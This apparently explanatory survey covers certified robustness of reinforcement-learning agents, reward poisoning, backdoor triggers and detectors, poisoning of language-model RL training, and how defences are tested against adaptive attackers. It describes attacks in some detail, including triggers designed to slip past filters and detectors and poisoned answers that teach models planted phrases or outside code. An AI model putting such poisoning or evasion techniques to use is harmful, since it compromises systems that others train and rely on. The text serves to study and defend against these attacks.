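Each number in the observation gets its own draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker adds a change $\delta_t$ at each step, subject to a budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\;\le B.$$

The attacker can spread the budget evenly or save it for the moment when the ball is about to reach the paddle.

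Noise makes a guarantee possible because it makes attacked and normal observations harder to tell apart. If the attacker's change is small compared with $\sigma$, most noisy observations that occur under attack could easily have occurred without one, so the victim can't do much worse on average.

Researchers had already turned this idea into certificates for image classifiers. The noisy versions of an image form a round cloud around the original, and an attack moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. But an agent acts over several steps, so the attacker can react to its earlier moves. If noise on one frame makes a Pong agent move its paddle the wrong way, the attacker can alter the next frame to make the mistake worse. If the paddle moves correctly, the attacker can save its budget. The change to the second frame therefore depends on the noise in the first, so the two frames together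 no longer form a round cloud moved by a fixed amount, and the proof for images doesn't apply.

### The proof in words

The repair builds on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. Suppose the victim's total reward reaches some threshold with probability $p$ under normal conditions. The lemma gives the lowest probability this event could have under attack. In the worst case, the event consists of the outcomes whose probabilities the attack reduces by the largest factor.

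Kumar and colleagues extend the lemma to attackers who react, in three steps.

1. They replace an attacker who makes random choices with one who doesn't. At least one of the random choices must do as much harm as the average, so the new attacker can always use that one.
2. They let the attacker spend its whole budget, which can't improve the victim's worst case.
3. They work backwards from the end of the episode. Once the earlier steps are fixed, the remaining noise is a round cloud again, and only the size of the remaining change matters. They can therefore merge the last two changes into one at the earlier step. Repeating this leaves a single change of size $B$ to one number in the first observation.

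The worst possible event is now simple: the noise on that one number stays below a threshold. For this to have probability $p$ without an attack, the threshold must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the calculation. The attack moves the number up by $B$, so the probability of reaching the reward threshold is still at least

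$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

The formula has to hold for every game and policy, and Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which altering one pixel in the first frame lowers the probability exactly to the bound. A better general formula would therefore need more information about the game or the policy. In other games, this attack isn't necessarily an attacker's best choice.

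| Success rate without an attack | $B/\sigma=0.5$ | $B/\sigma=1$ | $B/\sigma=1.5$ | $B/\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Small changes add up over an episode. If the attacker changes each of 200 observations by 0.05, then $B=0.05\sqrt{200}\approx0.71$. With $\sigma=0.5$, a success rate of 0.90 without an attack guarantees a success rate of only about 0.45 under attack.

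More noise lowers $B/\sigma$ but also makes the victim play worse, even in episodes with no attacker. In this example, doubling $\sigma$ to 1 improves the guarantee only if the victim still succeeds more than 72% of the time. Kumar and colleagues add noise during training too, so that the policy learns to cope with it.

To bound an average score, the designer plays many noisy games, estimates how often the score reaches each level, and applies the formula to each estimate. Suppose 90% of 10,000 games score 200 and the rest score 100, for an average of 190. After a small allowance for sampling error, the guaranteed average at $B/\sigma=1$ is about 147, with 95% confidence.

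### Results on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on four tasks, with 10,000 games for each certificate. Pong games ended after one goal, or about 100 steps, and Freeway games ended after 250 steps. The other two tasks were Cartpole, where the victim had to balance a pole, and Mountain Car, where it had to drive up a hill within 999 steps. Mountain Car has a continuous range of actions, so a certificate that the action stays exactly the same would be useless there.

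In Pong and Cartpole, the guaranteed reward of the smoothed agents was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under attack. This comparison is demanding because the guarantee holds against any attacker within the budget, while the undefended agents faced only one practical attack. Kumar and colleagues also obtained certificates for Freeway and Mountain Car, but they don't claim this advantage for them.

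The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the certificates were too pessimistic or the attack too weak, because random noise also makes an attacker's search harder.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has 21 goals. The formula allows for a game in which one early change ruins everything that follows, but a lost point in Pong has little effect on the next. An attacker who makes a change of size $0.5\sigma$ in each of 21 rounds makes a combined change of about $2.3\sigma$. For a policy with a success rate of 0.90, the formula then guarantees only 0.16, even though the change in each round is small. Splitting a long task into separate parts might give better guarantees, but only if the parts are independent.

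### Other ways to certify a noisy policy

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the attacker at each step instead of over the whole episode. Their agent averages its score for each action over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no change smaller than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big)$$

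can alter the action. With $q_1=0.8$, $q_2=0.6$ and $\sigma=0.5$, this certified radius is about 0.15. The rescaling requires the lowest and highest scores that the network can give, which CROP estimates from a sample of states. If the sample misses an extreme score, the radius could be too large.

CROP also bounds the total reward. One version explores every action that the attacker could cause and takes the worst outcome, which gives an absolute lower bound but can require a very large search. Another version adds noise to whole episodes and limits how fast the average reward can change as the attack grows. For a task scored 0 or 1 with a success rate of 0.90, that limit guarantees only 0.50 at $B/\sigma=0.5$ and 0.10 at $B/\sigma=1$, compared with 0.78 and 0.61 from policy smoothing. The proof for this version also treats the attacker's changes as a fixed sequence, so it may not cover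 an attacker who reacts to earlier noise. CROP acknowledges that the bound on the average can be loose and offers a tighter one on percentiles of the reward.

The researchers tested nine training methods and found that none was best in every case, though RADIAL did best on Freeway. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell regularly during play. They suggest that training could focus on the vulnerable states.

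Later work has tried to raise the guarantees. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) observe in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that the certified reward usually drops quickly to zero as the attacker's budget grows. Their method, CAMP, trains the victim to widen the gap between its best and second-best action under noise. Widening the gap directly made the victim overestimate its future rewards, so a second network learns the ordinary task and serves as a guide.

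In one version of Cartpole, CAMP doubled the certified reward for budgets between 0.2 and 1. The gains in Atari games were smaller. Training took about twice as long in most tasks, for example 28 GPU-hours instead of 13 for one-goal Pong.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises unreliable results. For a total reward $R$, they use

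$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],\qquad \beta<0.$$

With $\beta=-0.1$, a policy that always earns 5 is worth 5, while one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability is worth about 3.8. The proof builds on ReCePS, a 2024 method that searches for the worst reward over all distributions of episodes close enough to the normal one.

Training for caution generally raised the certified reward, especially for large budgets, even when the researchers judged the policy by its ordinary average. Too much caution lowered the certified reward again. Li and colleagues describe this as the first effort to improve certificates for learned policies rather than just calculate them, but CAMP was designed for the same purpose a year earlier.

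### A norm and a budget

Every certificate here depends on how it measures the attack, and a designer who picks the wrong measure may have a valid proof about an attack that nobody would use. RADIAL trains against attacks such as changing each pixel of an 84-by-84 image by 1/255, which would be hard to see. By the measure used in policy smoothing, the change to this one frame already has size 0.33. With $\sigma=0.1$, the larger of the two noise levels that Wang and colleagues used for Atari games, a success rate of 0.90 then gives a guarantee of about 0.02. Changing a single pixel by 10/255 exceeds the per-pixel limit but measures only 0.04 in policy smoothing, and the guarantee stays at 0.81.

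Larger changes, such as those that illusory and image-generating attacks can make, fall outside both limits even when they look natural. Suppose an attacker erases a pedestrian who occupies 10 by 20 pixels, changing each pixel by half the brightness range. This change has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 7, or 71 times $\sigma$, and the guarantee is practically zero. Raising $\sigma$ enough to cover it would obscure the rest of the picture with noise.

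Other attackers, such as the bystanders in Peng and colleagues' work and the retrained blockers in Gleave and colleagues' work, don't alter the sensor data. Oikarinen and colleagues' method covers only bounded changes to the input and not, for example, a change in the environment. They warn that words such as "certified" and "robust" can mislead people who don't know these limits.

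## What changes when the attack happens during training?

A certificate for a finished policy is of little use if the policy learned the wrong behaviour. In reward poisoning, an attacker falsifies the rewards during training so that the victim learns a policy the attacker has chosen. In a backdoor attack, the victim learns a policy that behaves normally until it observes a particular signal, called the trigger, and then acts harmfully.

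### A learner that shows its progress

A policy that keeps learning is not necessarily safer than a frozen one, even though it changes, because an attacker who can watch the updates knows how far the attack has got and what it still has to change. If the system learns from clicks or conversations, the attacker can see this progress in every recommendation or reply. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users deliberately taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release.

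Their own victim uses Q-learning. It keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from each action $a$ in each state $s$. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random. After each step, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\delta+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $s'$ is the next state, and $\delta$ is the amount the attacker adds to the true reward $r$. The attacker can't change any reward by more than $\Delta$.

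Suppose the victim rates "right" at 0.5 and "left" at 0.2, and the attacker wants it to prefer left. The victim tries left, stays where it is and earns −0.1. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the update would raise left to 0.275 without the attack. If the attacker adds 0.47 to the reward, left rises to 0.51, just above right. An attacker who sees the victim's table of values can calculate this amount and can stop changing the rewards once left is ahead. An attacker who follows a fixed schedule adds the same amount every time, even when left is already ahead.

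As in the meta-MDP of McMahan and colleagues, the adaptive attacker faces a Markov decision process, but its state now includes the victim's whole table.

### When poisoning must fail and when it can succeed

Whatever the attacker does, the victim's estimates eventually stay within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of their correct values. The attacker can cause a shift of this size by changing every reward by $\Delta$ in the same direction. If the best action's value exceeds the second-best's by more than twice this shift in every state, the victim eventually learns the correct policy. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a gap of at least 1 in every state, this is guaranteed if $\Delta$ is below 0.05.

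An attacker may care about only a few states. Let $G$ be the most that the victim would lose, in any of those states, by taking the attacker's preferred action once and then acting optimally. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta<\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,G\ \text{ means failure},\qquad \Delta>\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,G\ \text{ makes success possible.}$$

Below the first threshold, the attacker can't keep the victim on the target policy. Above the second, even a fixed schedule eventually works. The attacker makes a table in which its preferred actions have the highest values, calculates the rewards that would produce this table, and supplies them to the victim, whose learning algorithm still works as designed.

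The thresholds differ by a factor of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 199 for $\gamma=0.99$. In the main example, the victim walks along a row of five cells towards a goal at the right end, and the attacker wants it to bump into the wall whenever it is at the left end. The thresholds there are 0.0069 and 0.132. Attacks in the experiments still succeeded at 0.1, below the upper threshold, so that threshold isn't the true limit.

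The safety result holds for a victim that uses a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and lowers its learning rate at a suitable pace. The result covers the victim's final policy but not the reward it loses during training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gaps, but would help only if the attacker's limit stayed the same. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies the same question for linear environments.

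### What a fixed schedule costs the attacker

An attack that follows a fixed schedule may have to wait a long time for the victim to reach the target states. The adaptive attack by Zhang, Ma and colleagues uses false rewards to draw the victim to them. It begins with the target state farthest from the start, teaches the victim the wrong action there, and then moves on to the next target state without undoing the earlier lesson. In grid worlds, the number of steps required grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided that there are few target states and $\Delta$ is large enough.

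The paper's bound for the fixed schedule grows exponentially, but it is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove the claim that fixed attacks need exponentially many steps. The experiments do suggest that the claim is true. On rows of 3 to 12 cells, with the same limit of 2 on every attack, the cost of the best fixed schedule found grew roughly exponentially, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew linearly.

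They also report a larger difference on the five-cell row. Over 100,000 steps, the victim departed from the attacker's policy on 9,430 steps under a fixed schedule and on 30.4 under the adaptive attack. But the fixed schedule could change each reward by at most 0.2, and the adaptive attack by up to 1, so adapting doesn't explain the whole difference. When both had a limit of 0.1, adapting brought no advantage. On this task at least, limiting how much any single reward can influence the victim would remove much of what an attacker gains by watching it learn.

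This attacker sees the victim's table and knows the environment's rules, which few real attackers would. An attacker who only wants to do damage can succeed with less knowledge. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) attacked neural-network learners without knowing the learning algorithm or the environment's rules. They made the victims learn poor policies by falsifying rewards on a small fraction of training steps.

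### Working back to the true rewards

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who falsifies the whole reward function before the victim learns from it. Nothing limits the size of the changes, but the attacker picks the reward function closest to the original, by Euclidean distance, under which its target policy beats every other deterministic policy by at least a margin $\epsilon$.

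An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible leaves evidence that a defender can use. In an invented task with one state, actions A, B and C truly earn 6, 1 and 4. The attacker wants the victim to choose C with a margin of 2. The smallest change that achieves this lowers A to 4 and raises C to 6, leaving B alone because it is already far enough behind. A defender who knows the margin sees that A trails C by exactly 2 and suspects that the attacker has altered both. The defender also knows the direction of the change, because the true rewards must be $4+x$ for A and $6-x$ for C, for some $x\ge0$.

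The best defence is to choose A or C with equal probability. The unknown $x$ then cancels, so the victim averages 5 whatever $x$ is. Always choosing C would earn $6-x$, which has no lower limit. In larger tasks, the defender solves a linear program over how often the victim visits each state and takes each action. The resulting policy's true score is never below its score under the poisoned rewards.

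If the defender doesn't know the margin, it has to set an upper limit on it, and setting that limit too high or too low can be harmful. In the last two rows of this table, nobody has attacked, and the true rewards really are 4, 1 and 6.

| Attack | Defender's upper limit | Defended victim chooses | It earns | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| margin of 2 | 2 or more | A or C by coin toss | 5 | 4 |
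| margin of 3 | 2 | C | 4 | 4 |
| none | 2 or more | A or C by coin toss | 5 | 6 |
| none | below 2 | C | 6 | 6 |

In the second row, the defence gives no protection. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this always happens when the defender's limit is too low. A defender who is certain of an attack can set the limit as high as they like, because they can then infer the attacker's choice from the smallest margin in the poisoned rewards. But the defender may be unable to tell whether an attack has happened, because unpoisoned rewards can look exactly like poisoned ones.

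An attacker who expects this defence can choose a larger margin. In the example, raising it from 2 to 3 means changing two rewards by 2.5 each instead of 2. The attacker could also give several actions slightly different margins, so that the defender recognises only some of them as altered. In experiments, random noise added after the attack already weakened the defence in this way. Banihashem and colleagues leave attackers who plan around the defence to future work. They also prove that in some environments the defended victim can do worse than one that obeyed the attacker, because the defence guarantees a minimum score but not an improvement.

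### Backdoors and the safe subspace

A backdoor threatens anyone who uses a policy that somebody else trained. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it, since the policy plays well until the trigger appears. The trigger may be a patch of a few pixels in a corner of the screen in an Atari game, or a sequence of moves by the opponent in a two-player game.

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed a filter in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* that needs neither retraining nor access to the policy's internals. The defender records normal play and finds the directions in which the observations vary. These directions span the safe subspace, $E$. When the policy is in use, the filter projects every observation onto $E$ and discards the rest. For example, if a corner of the screen is always black in normal play, the filter removes a white patch there.

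The guarantee depends on the trigger lying entirely outside the safe subspace. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) states this assumption formally, with the attacker able to inject triggers only in $E^\perp$, the directions at right angles to $E$. For a trigger $f$ of this kind, the projection $P_E$ gives

$$P_E(s+f)=P_E(s),$$

so the policy receives the same input with or without the trigger. The assumption is still in use. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for programs that control mobile-phone networks, adopts it along with a limit on how abruptly the policy's output can change. Under these conditions, its developers report full recovery with as few as eight clean samples.

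An attacker who knows about the filter can choose a trigger that it won't remove. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes one for Breakout, a game in which the player knocks tiles out of a wall. The trigger is a missing tile. Tiles go missing in every normal game, so this change lies inside the safe subspace and the filter leaves it in place. The same filter had neutralised a simpler trigger without reducing the agent's score.

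Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, also designed a trigger to get past the filter, this time in the game Q\*bert. They varied the cutoff for counting a direction as safe. At every setting, either the attack still succeeded or the filter ruined the agent's play. They point out that their method of planting a backdoor works with almost any trigger, so the attacker can choose one after studying the defence. Neither result contradicts the proof, but both show that its assumption leaves out triggers an attacker can use.

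### PolicyGuard and the order of moves

*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) tries to detect the harmful behaviour itself. Its detector learns from 20,000 episodes in a clean environment. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that measures the uncertainty of each prediction, and this uncertainty rises when the combination of observation and action is unfamiliar. The model needs a complete episode, so to judge each step as it happens, the detector joins the events so far to the endings of recorded episodes and averages the results.

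AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoor step a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. PolicyGuard's AUROC averaged 0.856 on three Atari games with pixel triggers and 0.859 on four two-player games. An older detector, STRIP, did better on the Atari games, with 0.900, but it needs the probabilities the policy gives to each action. When the attacker kept the harmful behaviour in a separate program that took over when the trigger appeared, STRIP dropped to 0.482, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868.

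Against the attack of Rathbun and colleagues, PolicyGuard caught 75% of backdoor steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of normal steps, or about 20 in a normal episode of 200 steps. But backdoored Atari agents typically needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail, so the detector has several chances to catch the attack before the agent fails.

Guo and Huang prove that backdoor steps receive higher uncertainty on average, but they assume that these steps look unusual in the model's internal representation. An adaptive attacker would try to make them look normal. Guo and Huang tested this on Breakout by searching for a trigger pattern that minimised the detector's uncertainty, then training a backdoored policy to respond to it. The detector scored 0.837 against this attack and 0.869 against the ordinary one.

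However, Guo and Huang obtained this score with a detector that they updated after the attacker had optimised against the original version. They suggest that the trigger overfitted to the original detector and failed to transfer to the new one. They give no score for the original detector under this attack, so 0.837 doesn't show how PolicyGuard performs against an attacker who has studied the version in use.

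There is a case for updating the detector when the policy changes, because it is meant to learn the normal behaviour of the policy it guards. But the attacker can follow the same published procedure to build several detectors of its own and look for a trigger that deceives all of them, which would be a harder test of the defence.

In another test, on two of the two-player games, the attacker made the harmful actions resemble normal ones closely enough that both had similar uncertainty. The victim then learned the backdoor only when the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the training data, twice the usual share. Above that level, the victim's normal play became much worse, and an updated detector again gave the attack high scores. The difficulty of planting the backdoor is the more convincing result, because it doesn't depend on the update.

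### Correct answers with something added

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied a version in which several participants train their own copies of a model and share the answers they generate. Each participant scores the shared answers, usually by checking the format and the final result, and trains its copy to produce more answers like those that scored well.

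A malicious participant can submit correct answers that contain something unwanted, without falsifying any rewards. The training method gives every word in an answer the same credit, so the honest models learn the unwanted part along with the solution. When one participant in four was malicious, the honest models were adding a planted phrase to almost all their answers after about 40 rounds of training. Other attacks taught them a false piece of arithmetic, made them load outside code that an attacker could control, or more than doubled the length of their answers.

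Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. One checks whether the shared model could plausibly have produced each word. It stopped the planted phrase and the outside code but not the false arithmetic, because a small model makes such mistakes anyway. The other uses a separate language model to judge each answer. It also stopped the phrase and the code, and the honest models unlearned the false arithmetic after about 50 rounds. But in another test, this judge rejected about a quarter of good, honest answers.

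Neither defence stopped the overlong answers, which were correct and came from the model itself. The researchers suggest setting a length limit for each task. They did not design any of their attacks to evade a defence, and they warn that an attacker could add wording that causes the judging model to approve a poisoned answer.

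## How can one tell whether a defence was tested hard enough?

An agent that keeps its reward under attack may have a strong defence, or the attacker may have been weak. If the agent scores 80, its true worst case could be 78, which the attacker nearly reached, or 5, which the attacker missed by a wide margin. A defence that only makes attacks harder to find also raises the score, without improving the worst case.

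### How image-classification research learned this

Defences for image classifiers have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt to them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting doctored images. Many failed even against an attacker who didn't know which method was in use, and all ten failed when the attacker's objective was suited to the particular detector.

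*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. An attacker normally follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to an image increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences hid or distorted the gradient, but images that could fool the classifier still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

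Suppose a filter $g$ rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier $f$ sees the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attacker doesn't know which way to go. Athalye and colleagues ran the real filter to get the classifier's output, but calculated the direction as if the filter returned its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

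If a defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. If a defence runs a network many times in a row, the gradient may vanish or explode, and the attacker has to restate the problem to avoid the long calculation. Adversarial training didn't depend on any of these effects. It kept 47% accuracy on small colour photographs, which was consistent with its developers' claims.

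Almost no defence came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen recent defences they chose for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Some developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Others had the attacker maximise a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The new attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. The developers of twelve defences accepted the results, and the remaining team didn't reply.

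According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the cycle of new defences and new attacks continues. Adversarial training still withstands adaptive tests, but it scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack. Certificates obtained by adding random noise typically cover only changes so small that an attacker could exceed them without people noticing.

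### Which lessons apply to agents

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a weak attack. A single-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one, or an attacker without access to the network does better than one with access. Random search succeeds where a gradient-based attack fails, or a larger limit on the attack doesn't increase the damage. These signs apply to agents too. A planning attacker, for example, should do at least as well as a greedy one, because it could copy the greedy attack.

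Their remaining sign, an unlimited attack that doesn't always succeed, needs changing for agents. An attacker who can alter an image without limit should always fool a classifier, but unlimited control of an agent's observations may not be enough to reduce its reward to the minimum. The attacker can, however, show the same observation at every step. If the agent has no other information about the state, it can then do no better than the best plan that ignores observations. That plan earns 2/3 in Franzmeyer and colleagues' one-step example, so a defence that scored 0.9 there under an unlimited observation attack would have faced a weak attacker.

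Tramèr and colleagues' warning about the attacker's objective matters even more for agents, because greedy attacks can accidentally help the victim. Attackers trained to maximise the victim's total loss avoid this problem, but any one training run may fail. Testers should therefore train several attackers and report the most damaging one.

### Six checks for a reader

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a checklist for developers of image classifiers. A reader can ask similar questions about a defended agent.

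1. Is the allowed set stated? Without the size and kind of the attack, nobody can repeat the test or tell what it covers.
2. Did the attacker train on the complete defended system? Filters, detectors, memory and random choices all belong to the system.
3. Did the attacker move last? It didn't if the designer updated the defence afterwards, as Guo and Huang did with PolicyGuard's detector.
4. Does the adaptive attack do at least as much damage as the old one? If not, the search probably failed, as it seems to have done in many tests of Xiong and colleagues' filter.
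5. Is the attacker's compute reported, along with evidence that more training would not have helped?
6. Did the test include new attackers as well as those that the victim met in training?

Developers can complete a checklist and still test a defence too little. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) presents a defence trained against an attacking network, and its developers later went through the 2019 checklist item by item. They tested several kinds of attack, including one trained for their own model. But they also listed a standard attack by Carlini and Wagner as adaptive, although it wasn't designed for their defence.

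### Can a program do the adapting?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that automates part of the work by assembling attacks from reusable pieces. Its developers compared it with AutoAttack, then the leading standard test, on 24 defences. The tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples for ten models, and its attacks on the rest were about as strong or stronger.

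*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between an "adapted" attack, which a person designs for a particular defence, and a "self-adaptive" one, which also adjusts itself in response to the defence. The researchers studied attackers who see only a classifier's final label and so have to send it many similar images. The Blacklight defence looks for that similarity and rejects suspicious queries. Attackers can disguise their images by rotating or shifting them, but this may make the attack less efficient. The researchers used reinforcement learning to choose the disguises and the attack's other settings together.

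The learned attack got past Blacklight without feedback on which queries were rejected. An earlier attack, OARS, had required that feedback. The researchers also trained a defence in the same way, and it fully withstood OARS. That result alone is weak evidence that the defence is strong, because OARS was a response to Blacklight, but the researchers also let the learned attacker and defender adapt to each other. A person still has to think of the rotations and shifts before a program can learn when to use them.

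They argue that a defence is trustworthy only if its developers have tested it against an optimal adversary. For a large neural network, nobody can confirm that an attacker is optimal. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found a special case where this can be confirmed. Their defender adds a small shift, which may be random, to every image without knowing which image it is. If the boundary between two classes is flat near every image, a single gradient step is the best response to any such defence, so testing against that one attack is enough.

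In small problems, the meta-MDP gives the exact best attack, so a designer can check that the attacker's training finds it before using the same training on a larger system. Success on the small problem doesn't guarantee success on the large one, but failure would be a clear warning that the training may miss the best attack there too.

### Measuring robustness by the cost of an attack

Since most large systems fail against some attack, a designer could ask how much it costs to find one. Choose a level $v$ below which the victim counts as broken, and define

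$$C_v(\pi)=\text{the least compute that lets an attacker reduce the victim's value to } v \text{ or less}.$$

A defence can be rated by how much effort it takes to break, much as a safe is rated by how long it resists a burglar's tools. This can show progress even when no defence is perfect. *Attack as Defense* (2021) applies the idea to single images, using the effort needed to attack an image as a proxy for robustness. The result depends on which attack is used, though the paper tested several kinds and found only minor differences in how well its defence worked.

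Any successful attack gives only an upper bound on $C_v$, because a better method might need fewer resources. A slow attack can still break a defence. The gradient approximation of Athalye and colleagues often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, yet it helped to reduce several defended classifiers to 0% accuracy. The effort needed to find an attack also matters little to people who can copy it.

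The Go experiments show how easily a single figure for attack effort can mislead. The new attacker after nine rounds of defence needed less compute, relative to the victim's, than the original attacker had, but it won often only when the victim searched little. A useful estimate of effort therefore has to come with the victim's settings and the attacker's success rate. It should also include failed attempts and the researchers' own work, which compute alone leaves out.

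### Four recent defences

Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, protect a simulated car with three filters. One adds random noise to the observation, one rebuilds it with an autoencoder, and one keeps only the main directions in which normal observations vary. The policy receives the average of the three results. In highway driving, the fast gradient sign method attack cut the mean reward from 30.6 to 5.9. The filters raised it to 18.4 and lowered the collision rate from 0.50 to 0.09.

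The attacker calculated its changes for the policy without the filters, and the researchers don't report how large the changes were. They leave stronger attacks to future work. An adaptive test would be easy, because the attacker could include all three filters in its gradient and average out the noise. The noise filter passes on the attacker's change almost unaltered, so about a third of the change reaches the average through that filter alone. If the change also lies in the directions that the third filter keeps, another third gets through.

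In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested their system, REIN-EAD, much harder. REIN-EAD moves a camera around a face or an object to collect more views before identifying it. The attacker adds a printed patch, such as a pair of patterned glasses. In face recognition, the attacker tries either to impersonate someone else or to avoid being recognised.

Yang and colleagues attacked the vision network and the camera's movement policy separately. They also designed patches for a camera that moves at random, to approximate the whole system. The most successful of these adaptive attacks worked in 4.2% of impersonation attempts and 8.2% of attempts to avoid recognition. An older attack, 3DAdv, succeeded more often, at 7.4% and 13.5%. The tests used only about 100 pairs of faces, so the differences amount to a few pairs, but an adaptive attack built on 3DAdv shouldn't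 do even slightly worse than 3DAdv itself.

Yang and colleagues couldn't follow the gradient through all 16 camera steps because the calculation needed too much memory. They could for an earlier version with four steps, where the full attack helped 15.8% of faces avoid recognition, compared with 22.1% for the random-camera approximation. They suspect vanishing or exploding gradients, one of the problems Athalye and colleagues described in 2018.

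In object classification, the adaptive attack succeeded 29.0% of the time, while no other attack exceeded 4.3%, so the standard tests had understated the remaining risk by a factor of almost seven. The defence was still useful, since the next-best one failed 45.1% of the time under adaptive attack. For vehicle detection, Yang and colleagues report results for four standard attacks but no adaptive one.

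The table also includes PolicyGuard and AdvGame, the defence that trains language models against an attacker that rewrites requests.

| Defence | Limit on the attack | Did the attack target the complete defence? | Did the attacker move last? | Effect of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three filters | size not given | no | no | not tested |
| REIN-EAD, faces | patch covering 8% of the image | only in parts or by approximation | yes | less damage than an older attack |
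| REIN-EAD, objects | patch covering 20% of the object's frame | by approximation | yes | much more damage |
| REIN-EAD, vehicles | patch covering 25% of the vehicle's frame | no | no | not tested |
| PolicyGuard | trigger planted during training | yes, but an earlier version | no | slightly harder to detect |
| AdvGame | rewording that keeps the meaning, plus one attack that adds text | yes | yes for three published attacks, no for its own attacker | no new attacker trained |

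The attacks varied widely in effort. The attack on the three filters took one gradient step per observation, while Yang and colleagues used 150 steps for each patch in face recognition.

### Is harder testing worth the cost?

Adaptive testing takes skill and compute, and no amount of it proves that a defence is safe. A developer might reasonably argue that many real attackers copy published methods, so stopping those methods has practical value. A filter that takes little compute and needs no retraining may be worth installing for that reason alone. Tramèr and colleagues say claims that a technique makes a model more robust need support from a strong adaptive test, but they don't claim that the techniques they broke are worthless.

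The reply justifies using such a defence but not calling it robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* describes resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but not sufficient. A developer who has tested only known attacks can claim protection against them at the stated size. Even to claim that much, the developer needs to check normal performance and test other familiar attacks.

A better test does not have to be exhaustive. Including the three filters in the attacker's gradient would take little extra work, and reporting the stronger of the old and adaptive attacks would take none. Training many new attackers takes a lot of computation, so it makes most sense where a failure would do serious harm or where an attacker could repeat a successful attack many times.
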